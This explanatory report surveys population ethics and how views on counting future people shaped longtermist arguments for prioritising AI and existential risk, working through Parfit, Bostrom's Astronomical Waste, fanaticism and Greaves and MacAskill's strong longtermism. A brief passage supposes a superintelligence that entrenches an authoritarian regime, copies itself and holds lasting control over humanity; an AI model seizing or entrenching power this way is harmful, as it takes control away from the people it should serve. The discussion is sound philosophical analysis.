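# Population Ethics and AI Risk: How Arguments About Future People Shaped Early Longtermism and Why They Are Now Used Less

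## What population ethics asks, and why extinction raises it

Population ethics is the study of how to value outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. The question arises whenever a choice affects who will live later, as decisions about having children, climate policy and public health all do. Human extinction is the most extreme case because it would end billions of lives and also prevent every life that might have followed. Philosophers disagree about whether the absence of those later lives is a loss. This disagreement matters to the debate about artificial intelligence because some of the earliest arguments for prioritizing AI risk relied mainly on the interests of people who do not yet exist.

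Much of the later discussion goes back to a short comparison at the end of *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984). Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Peace is the best of these outcomes and extinction the worst, and that order is not in dispute. When Stefan Schubert and colleagues at Oxford put similar scenarios to members of the British public, with 80% in place of 99%, most respondents ranked them the same way, as The Psychologist reported. Parfit thought most people believe the difference between peace and the death of 99% is greater than the difference between the death of 99% and the death of everyone. He believed the second difference is very much greater. The Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation began only a few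 thousand years ago, so if the last 1% survive and recover, nearly all of civilised history may still lie ahead.

Parfit expected two very different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would say extinction is bad because it vastly reduces possible happiness. Others, who see little value in a mere sum of happiness, would say it is bad because it ends the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just world community, whose highest achievements would come in future centuries. David Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* collects further reasons from later writers, including the projects humanity would leave unfinished and the end of every nation, culture and family. So a person can share Parfit's conclusion without believing that it is good to add happy people to the world. But the claim that the second gap is *vastly* greater usually depends on the number of lives at stake, and therefore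 largely on whether a happy life that never begins counts as a loss.

### Ways of counting future people

On the total view, an outcome is better the greater its sum of wellbeing. Hilary Greaves, in *Population axiology*, a survey of the field, gives the formula, which in simpler notation is

V = N × W

where N is the number of people who ever live and W is their average lifetime wellbeing. Zero marks the point at which a life is just worth living. Every life above zero adds to the sum and every life below it subtracts, so adding a happy person makes the world better by exactly the amount of wellbeing in that person's life. The average view drops N and ranks outcomes by W alone.

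Critical-level views keep the sum but raise the bar:

V = N × (W − c)

Here c is a fixed level of wellbeing, which defenders of these views set above zero. Adding a person changes the value of the world by that person's wellbeing minus c, so adding a life that is worth living but falls below c makes the world worse. In *The structure of critical sets*, Bossert, Cato and Kamaga examine related views that replace the single level with a range. If an added person's wellbeing falls within the range, the outcomes with and without that person are not comparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

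Person-affecting views start from the idea that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for particular people. Greaves quotes the philosopher Jan Narveson's 1973 version: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". Versions differ over whose wellbeing they count.

The narrowest version, presentism, counts only people who are alive at the time of the decision. Greaves finds few if any serious defenders of it, and one of her cases shows why. One policy will give a future population blissful lives, and another will give a different population of the same size hellish ones. Under presentism the two policies are equally good, because neither affects anyone alive today.

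A wider version, called necessitarianism, adds up the wellbeing of everyone who will exist whatever we choose, including people not yet born. Peter Singer has discussed it sympathetically, and David Heyd has defended it. Oddly, adding a third option can change how the view compares the other two. Suppose Ann exists in both available outcomes, A and B, and is much happier in A. If we add a third outcome in which she never exists, her existence now depends on the choice, so her wellbeing no longer counts when comparing A and B, even though neither has changed. Greaves treats this dependence on the available options as a drawback, but notes that some philosophers consider it a virtue.

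In a choice between survival and extinction, the wider version covers almost the same people as the narrow one. The only people who exist in both outcomes are those already alive and any children born before the disaster, because all later births depend on survival.

Another view, the asymmetry, holds that creating a miserable life is bad while creating a happy life is not good, or much less so. Parfit introduced it through two cases. In one, a woman knows that if she conceives a child, it will live for a few years in pain that nobody can wholly relieve. In the other, a couple could have a happy child without burdening themselves or anyone else. Nearly everyone thinks it wrong to conceive the first child, and many people also think the couple have no moral reason to have the second. When used to score outcomes, the asymmetry gives full weight to possible lives that would be bad to live and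 reduced weight or none to those that would be good. It can be held alone or combined with other person-affecting claims.

Person-affecting views can differ in how they treat extinction. Parfit pointed out that bringing someone into existence may benefit that person, if their life is worth living. Anyone who accepts this can say that the best outcome is the one that gives people the greatest total benefit, including the benefit of existing. They will then count future happy lives much as the total view does. This report focuses on person-affecting views that give such lives little or no weight.

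### What each side finds hard to accept

The standard objection to the total view is what Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion. The total view implies that, for any population of ten billion people with excellent lives, some much larger possible population would be better, even though its members have lives barely worth living. If an excellent life scores 80, ten billion of them total 800 billion. A trillion lives that each score 1 total 1,000 billion, so the larger population is better on this view. Parfit compared this to finding that the greatest mass of milk might lie in a heap of bottles containing a single drop each. He granted that nobody could face this choice in practice, but he thought it was still a fair test of the principle, because we can easily imagine a life barely worth living and need only imagine very many of them.

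The conclusion is hard to avoid. *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* derives it from premises that sound mild, mainly that a large enough increase in numbers can make up for a *small* drop in everyone's wellbeing. Repeating that step leads to an immense number of people living just above zero. The average view avoids this result but has worse implications. Parfit noted that on this view the case for having a child depends on how well the ancient Egyptians lived, since their lives enter the average that the child would raise or lower. Critical-level views also avoid the result, but they have other problems that depend on c. If c is low, a vast population living barely above c is still better than a flourishing one. If c is high, adding a few people in torment can be better than adding many people with lives worth living. Greaves calls this last result, which the average view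 also implies, the Sadistic Conclusion.

Person-affecting views have their own difficulty, the non-identity problem. Parfit's main example is a community that must choose between conserving its resources and depleting them. Depletion raises the quality of life slightly for three centuries and then lowers it greatly for many centuries. But a large social policy changes whom people marry and when they conceive, and a child conceived a month or more later is a different child. After three centuries, Parfit supposed, nobody in the community would have been born if the other policy had been chosen. The people who live with the results of depletion have lives worth living and would never have existed under conservation, so depletion is worse for nobody who ever lives. If what is bad must be bad for someone, then depletion is not wrong, even though the people of the later centuries seem plainly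 to have a complaint.

Some writers accept that result. Parfit thought it showed that the principle was false, and he used a further case to argue that it makes no moral difference who is affected. Suppose there is money for only one of two medical programmes. One tests pregnant women for a treatable condition that would otherwise leave the child they are carrying with a handicap. The other tests women before conception for a condition that would have the same effect and can't be treated but passes within two months, and advises those who have it to wait before conceiving. Each programme would lead to 1,000 healthy births a year in place of 1,000 births with the handicap. Cancelling the pregnancy tests would be worse for the children born with the handicap as a result, but cancelling the other tests would be worse for no one, because women who waited would have had different children. Those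 who disagree with Parfit and think the pregnancy tests have the stronger claim will find some truth in person-affecting views, though they need not think the other programme worthless.

Even the simple idea that an extra happy life is neutral is hard to state. Greaves sets out an argument by John Broome. If a world with Ben at wellbeing 5 is exactly as good as a world without him, and so is a world with Ben at wellbeing 100, then the two worlds containing Ben are equally good. But that is false, since Ben is far better off in the second and nobody is worse off. A defender can reply that worlds with different populations are not comparable at all, but this rules out judgments that nobody wants to give up, such as that it would be worse to add one person if doing so turned everyone else's bliss into hell.

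Gustaf Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proved that no ranking of populations can meet five conditions that each look hard to deny, so these troubles are not due to a lack of ingenuity. One condition is that if two populations are the same size, and one is perfectly equal with everyone in it better off than everyone in the other, then it is the better of the two. None of the conditions simply forbids the Repugnant Conclusion, so accepting that conclusion is not enough to avoid the contradiction. The total view avoids it only by implying something harsher, that enough lives barely worth living outweigh any number of lives of terrible suffering.

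*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021), a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and demographers, argues that implying the Repugnant Conclusion does not by itself make a theory inadequate, and that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the central goal of research. The signatories do not endorse the conclusion or the total view, and they agreed for different reasons. Some distrust intuitions about very large numbers, while others doubt that the choice could ever arise. The statement rejects what many had taken to be a decisive objection to the total view, but it gives no positive reason to adopt that view.

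### A worked example

Suppose a disaster kills all 8 billion people alive and so prevents 100 billion later lives. Each person alive had 40 good years left, and each later life would have had 80. If one good year counts as one unit, the people alive lose 8 billion × 40 = 320 billion units, and the later lives would have held 100 billion × 80 = 8,000 billion. On the total view, the loss is 8,320 billion units, about 96% of it in lives that never begin. If only people alive today count, the loss is 320 billion units.

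Parfit's comparison needs one more case, a disaster that kills 99% of people and leaves 80 million survivors. They recover and have the same number of descendants, 100 billion, with the same quality of life. The table gives the loss in billions of units.

| View | Loss if 99% die | Further loss if the last 1% die too |
|---|---|---|
| Total view | 317 | 8,003 |
| Only people alive today count | 317 | 3 |
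| Only people who exist whatever we do count | 317 | 3 |
| Asymmetry, happy later lives count for nothing | 317 | 3 |
| Asymmetry, happy later lives count at one tenth | 317 | 803 |
| Critical level of 60 | 317 | 2,003 |
| Critical level of 90 | 317 | a gain of 997 |

On the total view, the second gap is about 25 times the first, which agrees with Parfit's belief that the second is larger. On the narrowest view, the first gap is 99 times the second, which agrees with the opinion he attributed to most people. The critical-level rows use the same subtraction as the formula above. With c at 60, each later life of 80 adds 20. With c at 90, each adds −10, so preventing those lives counts as an improvement. The level cancels out for people already born, because they exist in every outcome. The average view gives no figure without an estimate of the wellbeing of everyone who has ever lived.

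The result in the strict asymmetry's row depends on the example's assumption that all the later lives are happy. If the example also included 4 billion wretched lives at −80 each, extinction would prevent 320 billion units of misery, equal to what the living lose. With more such lives, extinction would be the better outcome on this view. That approaches the antinatalist position described in Melinda Roberts's *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition?* (2025), on which extinction is obligatory even if everyone who came later would have been happy.

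The figure of 100 billion later lives is also an assumption, and on the total view the answer depends on it. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* starts from a simple model in which each century of human life has value v and each century carries the same chance r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r, which is 4v if r is 20% and 999v if r is 0.1%. Someone who accepts the total view but expects extinction risk to stay high forever should therefore think Parfit's second gap is much smaller than the length of the Earth's habitable future alone suggests.

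Views that score outcomes very differently can still lead to the same decision. A post on the blog of the Oxford Uehiro Centre, a research centre in practical ethics, describes a choice between saving 100 million people from malaria with virtual certainty and averting a 10% chance of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. With 8 billion people alive, averting the war saves 800 million in expectation. That makes it the better choice even if future people don't count, and under the total view, which includes them, the margin is larger.

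The agreement ends when the probability is small enough. In *Debating myself on whether extra lives lived are as good as deaths prevented*, a dialogue with himself on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky compares preventing up to 10,000 untimely deaths with reducing extinction risk by 1% of 1% of 1% of 1%, or one in a hundred million. One side of the dialogue, speaking for all the people who could ever exist, estimates that the reduction would help about 100 million of them. For the 8 billion people alive now, it would save 80 lives in expectation, far fewer than 10,000. Whether different views in population ethics support the same recommendation therefore depends heavily on how likely the disaster is and how much the available effort can reduce that likelihood, which are factual questions that population ethics doesn't address.

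### Extinction and other existential catastrophes

Extinction risk is the chance that all human beings die. Existential risk is broader. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, which Thorstad quotes, covers the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth and any permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for a desirable future. A world government that kept everyone poor and unfree forever, with no prospect of reform, would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. A global catastrophe kills a large share of humanity but may leave room for recovery. Parfit's 99% war would be a global catastrophe if the survivors rebuilt, and an existential catastrophe if they never could. Powerful AI systems could in principle cause any of these catastrophes, by killing people or by placing the survivors under lasting control.

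On the total view, extinction differs in importance from other catastrophes only by how much future wellbeing is lost. If 100 billion later people would otherwise have lived at 80 units of wellbeing each, extinction loses 8,000 billion units. If those people live at 10 units each instead, the loss is 7,000 billion, which is nearly as bad. If they live at −10 each, the loss is 9,000 billion, which is worse than extinction.

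Person-affecting views draw the line between these cases in a different place. On these views, extinction is bad because it kills the people alive, and the absence of later generations adds little or nothing. If a catastrophe instead leaves later generations in existence but miserable, their lives count in full under the asymmetry, and 100 billion of them at −10 make a loss of 1,000 billion, about three times the loss to the living from extinction. But if the later people have lives at 10, poor but worth living, the case has the structure of Parfit's depletion example. A different course of history would have produced different people, so nobody can say that the catastrophe made them worse off, and a person-affecting view can count a loss only if it has some answer to the non-identity problem. On views that count only people alive today, neither case matters except for any harm to the living.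 An argument for preventing extinction and an argument for preventing a permanently bad future can therefore rest on different moral premises, even when an author presents both as arguments about existential risk.

These questions might have stayed in philosophy departments without effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. Its members compare charities, careers and causes, and to compare a malaria programme with work on extinction risk, they need to decide how much value to give lives that have not begun. Longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, grew up within the movement. Strong longtermism goes further and holds that effects on the far future are the most important feature of our most important choices today. The entry on *Derek Parfit* in the movement's online wiki includes his comparison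 of peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone. Several signatories of the 2021 statement, including Nick Beckstead, Hilary Greaves, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, are also leading longtermist writers. The total view gives longtermists their most direct reason to prioritise preventing extinction, because the number of people who could one day live may be many times the 100 billion in the example.

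## Bostrom's "Astronomical Waste" (2003): why safety should come before speed

The number of people who could live in the future depends on how long civilisation lasts and how far it spreads. In *Astronomical Waste*, published in *Utilitas*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives a civilisation could support if it settled the galaxies around our own. He first pointed out that stars are already giving off unused energy, which an advanced civilisation could use to support people with good lives. Each year before such a civilisation arises, the good lives it could have supported in that year are lost, and on the total view this is a loss like any other.

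### From stars to lives

Bostrom's estimates cover the Virgo Supercluster, a group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way and that he roughly estimates to contain 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. A larger region would give larger numbers, but other civilisations would be more likely to have settled parts of it first.

His higher estimate assumes that computers could run human minds. He takes from earlier writers a figure of 10⁴² operations per second for a planet-sized computer powered by one star, and a figure of 10¹⁷ or less for the human brain. The supercluster could then support

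10¹³ × 10⁴² ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸ minds

at any one time. If a life lasts about a century, each century of delay costs 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so the loss is roughly 10²⁹ lives per second.

The lower estimate assumes that everyone is a biological human. If an average star could sustain ten billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³, and each second of delay would prevent more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom also mentions a published figure of 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but he sets it aside because it assumes that a civilisation could use all the energy now going to waste, which no known technology comes close to doing. He says the exact numbers don't matter, only that they are huge.

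These figures describe a loss of value only under some further assumptions. The lives must be worth living, which Bostrom thinks likely for any civilisation capable of settling galaxies. Value must also add up across people, so that one person's happiness counts no less because many others are happy, and it must not shrink merely because it comes later. Bostrom thinks these assumptions can be relaxed somewhat. If variety is part of what makes a world good, for example, extra people may add less and less of it, but the conclusion can still hold if another important part of the good keeps growing with numbers. Value could also lie in relationships, character or the appreciation of beauty, as well as in pleasure. But the argument does require the aim of maximising total wellbeing, as he acknowledges later in the article.

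### Trading risk against delay

Bostrom puts safety before speed because a delay removes only a small part of the future, while an existential catastrophe removes all or most of it. Settling the supercluster one second sooner would add at least ten trillion lives, a benefit few charities could match, but an argument for speed based on this figure leaves out the chance that humanity never settles the supercluster at all.

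He puts the exchange rate at more than 10 million years of delay for a single percentage point of existential risk. His stated reason is that galaxies last for billions of years, whereas any delay we could realistically cause would last years or decades. He doesn't write out the calculation, but it is short. Suppose the resources stay usable for T years and produce value at a steady rate. A delay of d years then loses a fraction d/T of the total, and a catastrophe with probability p loses a fraction p in expectation. The two losses are equal when

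d = p × T

With p at 0.01 and T at one billion years, d is 10 million years. A longer T gives a longer delay.

The argument for putting safety ahead of speed depends on how long the future could last, not on the number of lives per second. On the lower estimate, a billion years would contain 10³⁰ lives, so one percentage point of risk means an expected loss of 10²⁸ lives, the same as 10 million years of delay. The higher estimate multiplies both losses by the same factor, so they remain equal. If humanity could expect only another 10,000 years, one percentage point of risk would equal just a century of delay. The population figures matter when safety or speed is compared with something else, such as relieving poverty today.

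*Astronomical waste*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, reaches a similar result with a different argument, which it credits to a 2013 blog post by Paul Christiano. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so we should not expect natural processes to destroy more than about one part in 10 billion of its potential each year. A decade of delay would then lose a billionth of the attainable value. A 0.1% risk of existential catastrophe over the same decade would lose a thousandth in expectation, which is a million times as much.

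Bostrom concludes that for utilitarians who accept the total view, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four". He adds that even the slightest effect on the chance of eventual settlement outweighs any effect on its timing, which slightly overstates what his exchange rate supports. If T is one billion years, a precaution that delays settlement by a decade is worthwhile only if it lowers existential risk by more than one in a hundred million. Some precautions could fail to meet even that very low threshold.

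Putting safety first does not always mean slowing technology down, because some new technologies could reduce existential risk, even though new technologies may cause most of it, as the wiki entry assumes. On Bostrom's argument, speeding up or slowing down development matters mainly because of how it affects risk. The 2003 article applies this to technology in general, and his 2014 book *Superintelligence* applies similar reasoning to AI.

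### If potential people do not count

Bostrom then asks what a utilitarian with a person-affecting view should do. On this view, as he describes it, our obligations are primarily to people who exist now and people who will come to exist. In practice, this includes almost no one who isn't already alive. Bostrom explains in a footnote that any action with a significant effect on the future changes who is born, as in Parfit's depletion example, so it usually makes no future person better or worse off, except those who will develop from existing embryos and fetuses.

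The conclusion depends on whether any of those people could live long enough to benefit from settling space. If none could, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or 240 billion years in total. Lowering the risk by one percentage point would save 2.4 billion years in expectation, equivalent to preventing 60 million early deaths. Bostrom puts the harm from extinction in the same broad range as the harm from poverty, hunger and disease. On this assumption, reducing existential risk is very important but does not automatically come first, and the best cause for a particular person depends on detailed calculations about where they can contribute most. Delaying space settlement would not harm people alive today, because none of them would live to benefit from it.

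Bostrom thinks it would be overconfident to give less than a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to benefit. Medicine might learn to halt and reverse ageing, perhaps through nanotechnology, or technological progress might accelerate sharply within their lifetimes. He takes the poor record of such forecasts as a reason not to be too confident that these breakthroughs won't happen.

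Even then, the benefit might be modest. Extra wealth does little for someone whose basic needs are met, and Bostrom doubts that Bill Gates is dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But advanced technology might turn resources into much longer lives and greater mental powers, whose value need not diminish in the same way. If their value doesn't diminish, a 1% chance of a billion more years of good life is worth 10 million years in expectation, far more than the 40 years someone would otherwise lose to extinction. This step also relies on an unlikely outcome, though 1% is not a tiny probability.

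These assumptions make extinction much worse for people alive today. They also make dying of old age much worse, because anyone who dies before the technology arrives misses the same benefit. The modified conclusion is that person-affecting utilitarians should weigh the risk that a catastrophe kills everyone against the risk that people alive today die before they can benefit. Faster progress reduces the second risk, so speed has value on this view, though it has almost none on the total view.

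Bostrom does not say how much delay a given reduction in risk would justify in this case, but a rough estimate is easy to work out. Slightly under 1% of the world's population dies each year. If everyone who survives until the technology arrives gains enormously, a year's delay deprives nearly 1% of people alive today of that gain. One percentage point of extinction risk gives them about the same expected loss. Reducing the risk by one percentage point therefore justifies a little more than a year of delay, compared with over 10 million years on the total view. Bostrom returned to this conflict in a 2026 paper on when to build superintelligence, an AI system that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

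### From delay to lives saved today

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom compared reducing existential risk with saving lives now. His conservative case leaves out both space settlement and digital minds. It supposes that a billion people live on Earth at any one time and that this continues for a billion years. Thorstad, in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, sets out the calculation. A billion people over a billion years makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or slightly more than 10¹⁶ lives of present length. One millionth of one percentage point is a probability of 10⁻⁸, so reducing existential risk by that amount saves

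10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

in expectation, or 100 million.

Almost all of this result comes from counting potential people. If they count for nothing, the gain falls to the 80 present lives that Karnofsky compared with the same 100 million in his dialogue. Saving 80 lives would still be worthwhile if it cost little enough, but it would no longer automatically outrank ordinary charity.

However, the result can hold even if potential lives are heavily discounted. If each counted for only a thousandth as much as a present life, the expected gain would still be equivalent to about 100,000 present lives. Someone who rejects the total view could therefore still reach Bostrom's conclusion if they give happy future lives some weight, but not if they hold the strict asymmetry.

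The calculation also assumes that avoiding a catastrophe guarantees survival for the whole billion years. Thorstad objects that lowering the risk over such a long period by even 10⁻⁸ could require cutting the risk in each century to little more than one in a million.

In the same paper, Bostrom gave a much larger estimate, of at least 10⁵² lives, for a civilisation that spreads between the stars and runs minds on computers. Tarsney (2023) quotes the passage in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*. Bostrom supposes that this estimate has only a 1% chance of being right, and values lowering existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, at 10²⁰ lives. His inputs give 10³⁰ lives, ten billion times his figure, though either number would far exceed the value of any ordinary good.

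Bostrom's article used "astronomical waste" for the cost of delay, which he argued was less important than the cost of extinction. Later writers have mostly used the phrase for the cost of extinction, a change documented in the EA Forum entry. In 2012 Carl Shulman used it for what humanity would lose if an asteroid suddenly wiped it out, and in 2019 Siebe Rozendal described extinction itself as an astronomical waste. The entry suggests "astronomical stakes" for this newer meaning, after the title of a talk Bostrom gave in 2015. The newer use makes it easy to forget that the article was also about speed, on which its advice to total utilitarians differed from its advice to person-affecting utilitarians.

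### Tiny probabilities of vast value

Bostrom's 2013 calculation multiplies a very small probability by a very large value. Many people distrust this kind of reasoning even if they agree that potential people count. The standard illustration is Pascal's mugging, a problem named by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2007. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) presents it as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to Pascal. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal thinks the chance that the mugger can and will do this is one in 10 quadrillion. The offer still has an expected value of 100 happy days, so Pascal hands over his wallet, because he always maximises expected value.

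Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* retells the mugging without magic, using Bostrom's conservative figure of ten quadrillion future lives. A stranger in a pub tells a descendant of Pascal that a secret organisation is about to release a plague that will kill everyone. He says that the brewery that makes the pub's beer also develops vaccines, and that the price of one more pint will keep the vaccine factory's electricity on. Pascal gives the plague a one in a billion chance of being real and, if it is, gives the pint a one in a million chance of making the difference. The combined chance is one in a quadrillion, so buying the pint saves ten lives in expectation. Pascal replies that humanity is 99% likely to die out early anyway, but even then the pint saves a tenth of a life in expectation.

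The stranger then points out that this reasoning applies to more than the pint. Driving to one shop rather than another might very slightly change the chance of colliding with a diplomat who is about to prevent a nuclear war. Pascal answers that he could invent an equally far-fetched story about the other shop. But the two risks are unlikely to be exactly equal, and with so much at stake, even a minute difference would determine where he should shop.

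"Fanaticism" is philosophers' term for the willingness to give up a sure good for an arbitrarily small chance of a sufficiently great one. *In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) argues that avoiding it also has serious drawbacks, because anyone who does so must refuse some trades that look clearly worthwhile. A person might trade a certain good for a 99% chance of something vastly better, then trade that for 99% of the previous chance of something vastly better again, and so on. Each trade looks attractive, but after about 3,450 of them the chance of getting anything has fallen to one in a quadrillion, the same as in the pint example. To avoid this, the person must refuse at least one trade, although it looks no worse than the others.

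Wilkinson describes other problems with avoiding fanaticism. Some ways of avoiding it make the ranking of our options depend on remote events that we can't affect, including events in ancient Egypt. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of his paper explains that if multiplying every payoff by the same amount is not supposed to change how we rank our options, avoiding fanaticism sometimes means choosing a minuscule benefit over a vast one because the minuscule benefit is very slightly more likely.

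Tarsney replies that catastrophe and survival each have a substantial chance, and that work to reduce existential risk moves a little probability from one to the other, much as a single vote slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning. A rule of ignoring very unlikely outcomes may therefore not apply. Tarsney accepts that people who dislike betting on an almost impossible event will probably also dislike betting on a tiny change in probability. But he argues that a rule broad enough to reject both kinds of bet conflicts with three modest principles: preferences should not go round in a circle, we should prefer an option that is plainly better, and any outcome could be made better or worse.

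Barrett, in *In Defence of Moderation*, denies that these arguments force us to accept fanaticism. He argues that some of them defeat only the less plausible alternatives, and that the rest raise problems for fanatics too. He compares theories of choice to classical mechanics, which works for ordinary objects and speeds but fails at the extremes. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, takes a middle position, arguing that in real circumstances any reasonable view must very often rank options by expected value, but that we have some freedom to decline sufficiently extreme bets.

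The objection is weaker the more we can reduce the risk. Bostrom's 2003 exchange rate used a reduction of one full percentage point, which is large enough to take seriously without a theory of how to treat very small probabilities. With 8 billion people alive, it would save 80 million of them in expectation. A reduction of a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would save, in expectation, less than a billionth of one life among people alive today, so the case for it depends entirely on counting potential people and on accepting expected value even when the probabilities are this small.

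## Strong longtermism (2013 to 2025): does the case need the total view?

Bostrom's strongest conclusion applied only to utilitarians who accept the total view. Later philosophers tried to reach a similar conclusion from premises that more people could accept. Nick Beckstead made an early attempt in his 2013 doctoral dissertation. A 2019 draft of *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, quotes his main thesis that what matters most in expectation is doing what is best for the "general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions, billions and trillions of years. A trajectory can be better because it lasts longer or because people live better lives, so the thesis covers more than preventing extinction.

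Beckstead also argued against person-affecting views. His thesis needs some answer to them because two trajectories that diverge today soon contain different people, as in Parfit's depletion example, and on many person-affecting views neither trajectory is then better for anyone. Rejecting these views does not require accepting the total view, because with enough future lives, as in Bostrom's 2013 figures, giving each one even a small weight is enough to support his thesis. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* still refers readers to Beckstead for a careful statement of the standard argument, but allows that there are reasonable objections to the argument's premises.

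### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

The best-known version is the working paper by Greaves and MacAskill (2021), also titled *The Case for Strong Longtermism*. It makes two claims about the most important decisions people face today, such as how a society spends money or how a graduate chooses a career. The first is that every option that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, which begins about a century from now. The second is that every such option does much more good in the far future than in the near future. Both claims compare expected effects, given what we know when we decide. Greaves and MacAskill do not deny that saving lives today does a great deal of good.

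They therefore need to show that at least one available option does far more good after the first century than anything else can do within it. Their benchmark for near-term work is insecticide-treated bednets, which save a life from malaria for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They argue that even if most effects fade, an action can still make a predictable difference in a thousand years if it slightly changes the chance that the world enters one persistent state rather than another. A persistent state is a condition that the world tends to stay in for an extremely long time once it is there. Extinction is one, since humanity would almost certainly not evolve again, and they argue that survival is another.

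The size of that effect depends on how many people will live in the future. If humanity stays on Earth and lasts about as long as a typical mammal species, there will be about 10¹⁴ more lives. If biological humans fill the Milky Way, there could be 10³⁶, and even a 0.01% chance of that adds 10³² to the expected number. Greaves and MacAskill use 10²⁴ as their main estimate. Because some readers will distrust a result driven by small chances of enormous futures, they repeat every calculation with 10¹⁸ and with a "restricted" figure of 10¹⁴, which excludes any possibility of space settlement or digital minds.

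The most concrete example in "The Case for Strong Longtermism" is the Spaceguard Survey, which NASA began in 1996 to find asteroids that might hit the Earth. By 2012 it had cost $71 million and tracked over 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. The calculation assumes that an impact by an asteroid ten kilometres wide would have a 1% chance of causing extinction, and that early warning would cut that chance by a twentieth. On these assumptions, each $100 lowered the risk of extinction by at least 5 × 10⁻¹⁶. If there would otherwise be 10²⁴ future lives, each $100 saved at least 500 million of them in expectation.

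Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, gives the result as fourteen cents per life saved. The figure seems to come from dividing the survey's whole cost of $71 million by 500 million lives. But the 2021 paper estimates 500 million lives for each $100, so its main estimate implies a cost of far less than a cent per life. With 10¹⁸ future lives the cost is 20 cents, which is closer to Thorstad's figure. With 10¹⁴ it is $2,000, about half the cost of saving a life with bednets.

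The paper makes similar estimates for other risks. The table gives the expected number of lives saved per $100.

| Use of the money | 10²⁴ future lives | 10¹⁸ future lives | 10¹⁴ future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaceguard Survey | 500 million | 500 | 0.05 |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 300,000 | 0.3 | 0.00003 |
| Preventing pandemics | 200 million | 200 | 0.02 |
| AI safety and policy | 1 trillion | 1 million | 100 |
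| Bednets, near-term effects only | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

If there are 10¹⁴ future lives, bednets do more good per dollar than pandemic prevention or further asteroid searches. The Spaceguard Survey does only twice as much good per dollar as bednets, and it is already largely complete. AI is the only remaining option in the table that does better than bednets, by a factor of 4,000, but its estimate has the weakest evidence, and Greaves and MacAskill say that no hard quantitative evidence exists. They note that expert estimates of the risk of existential catastrophe from superintelligence tend to fall between 1% and 10%, and they use 0.1% to be cautious. They then judge that $1 billion of well-directed spending would remove at least 1% of that risk, which gives a reduction of 0.001 percentage points.

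They defend these inputs by asking what a critic would have to believe. AI safety would do worse than bednets if only 10¹⁴ lives were to come, the chance of catastrophe were 0.001%, and $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that chance. They find this combination unreasonable but concede that the matter is contentious. They also say the estimate depends on how little anyone was spending at the time. Open Philanthropy, the only major foundation focused on AI safety, was giving less than $30 million a year. They were not sure that strong longtermism would still hold in a world that already spent a tenth of its income on the best long-term projects.

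Most of the results in the table depend on counting future lives. If only the 8 billion people alive today count, the Spaceguard Survey costs about $25 million per life saved. The estimate for AI is $12,500 per life saved, about three times the cost for bednets, so a more optimistic guess about what the money can achieve would put AI ahead of bednets whether or not future lives count.

### From extinction to the lives of people who will exist anyway

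The 2019 draft called the claim that extinction would be astronomically bad "relatively fragile" to reasonable differences in moral view. Someone might give no weight to extra happy lives, count suffering more heavily than happiness, or doubt that future lives will be good on average. The 2021 paper accepts that on a person-affecting view extinction is in itself at worst neutral, because it leaves nobody in existence who is worse off. The deaths of people alive at the time are a separate, near-term harm. The paper then shifts its example from whether there will be a large future population to how well its members will live.

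Greaves and MacAskill's main case is superintelligence. Suppose an authoritarian state develops it first and uses it to take over the world. AI police and soldiers could prevent rebellions and coups. The leader could hand power to an AI system that was built to pursue his goals, did not age and could copy itself, so the regime might last as long as civilisation does. It might also want a large population, since almost any ambitious goal is easier with more resources and workers. In this case many people will live whatever we do, and preventing such a regime is meant to make their lives better. Greaves and MacAskill argue that improving the lives of a large population of roughly fixed size is good on nearly every plausible view. It is good even if the future will contain more misery than happiness, in which case preventing extinction might do harm.

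The 2019 draft includes examples that do not depend on AI. A hotter climate could slow economic growth and leave all later generations poorer. A world government could emerge after a war or from existing international bodies, and its constitution could suit the few nations that were powerful when it began. Without rival states, it might never have to reform.

Changing the example helps less than it first appears to, because different people would exist under the regime than without it. If people have 10 units of wellbeing each under the regime and 80 each without it, then on what the paper calls a "wide" person-affecting view, we can pair each person in one population with someone in the other and count a gain of 70 units for each pair. On a "narrow" view, the two outcomes are not comparable because nobody exists in both. Greaves and MacAskill dismiss narrow views as implausible for this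 reason. But someone who already accepts that depletion is not wrong will see no reason to change their mind here.
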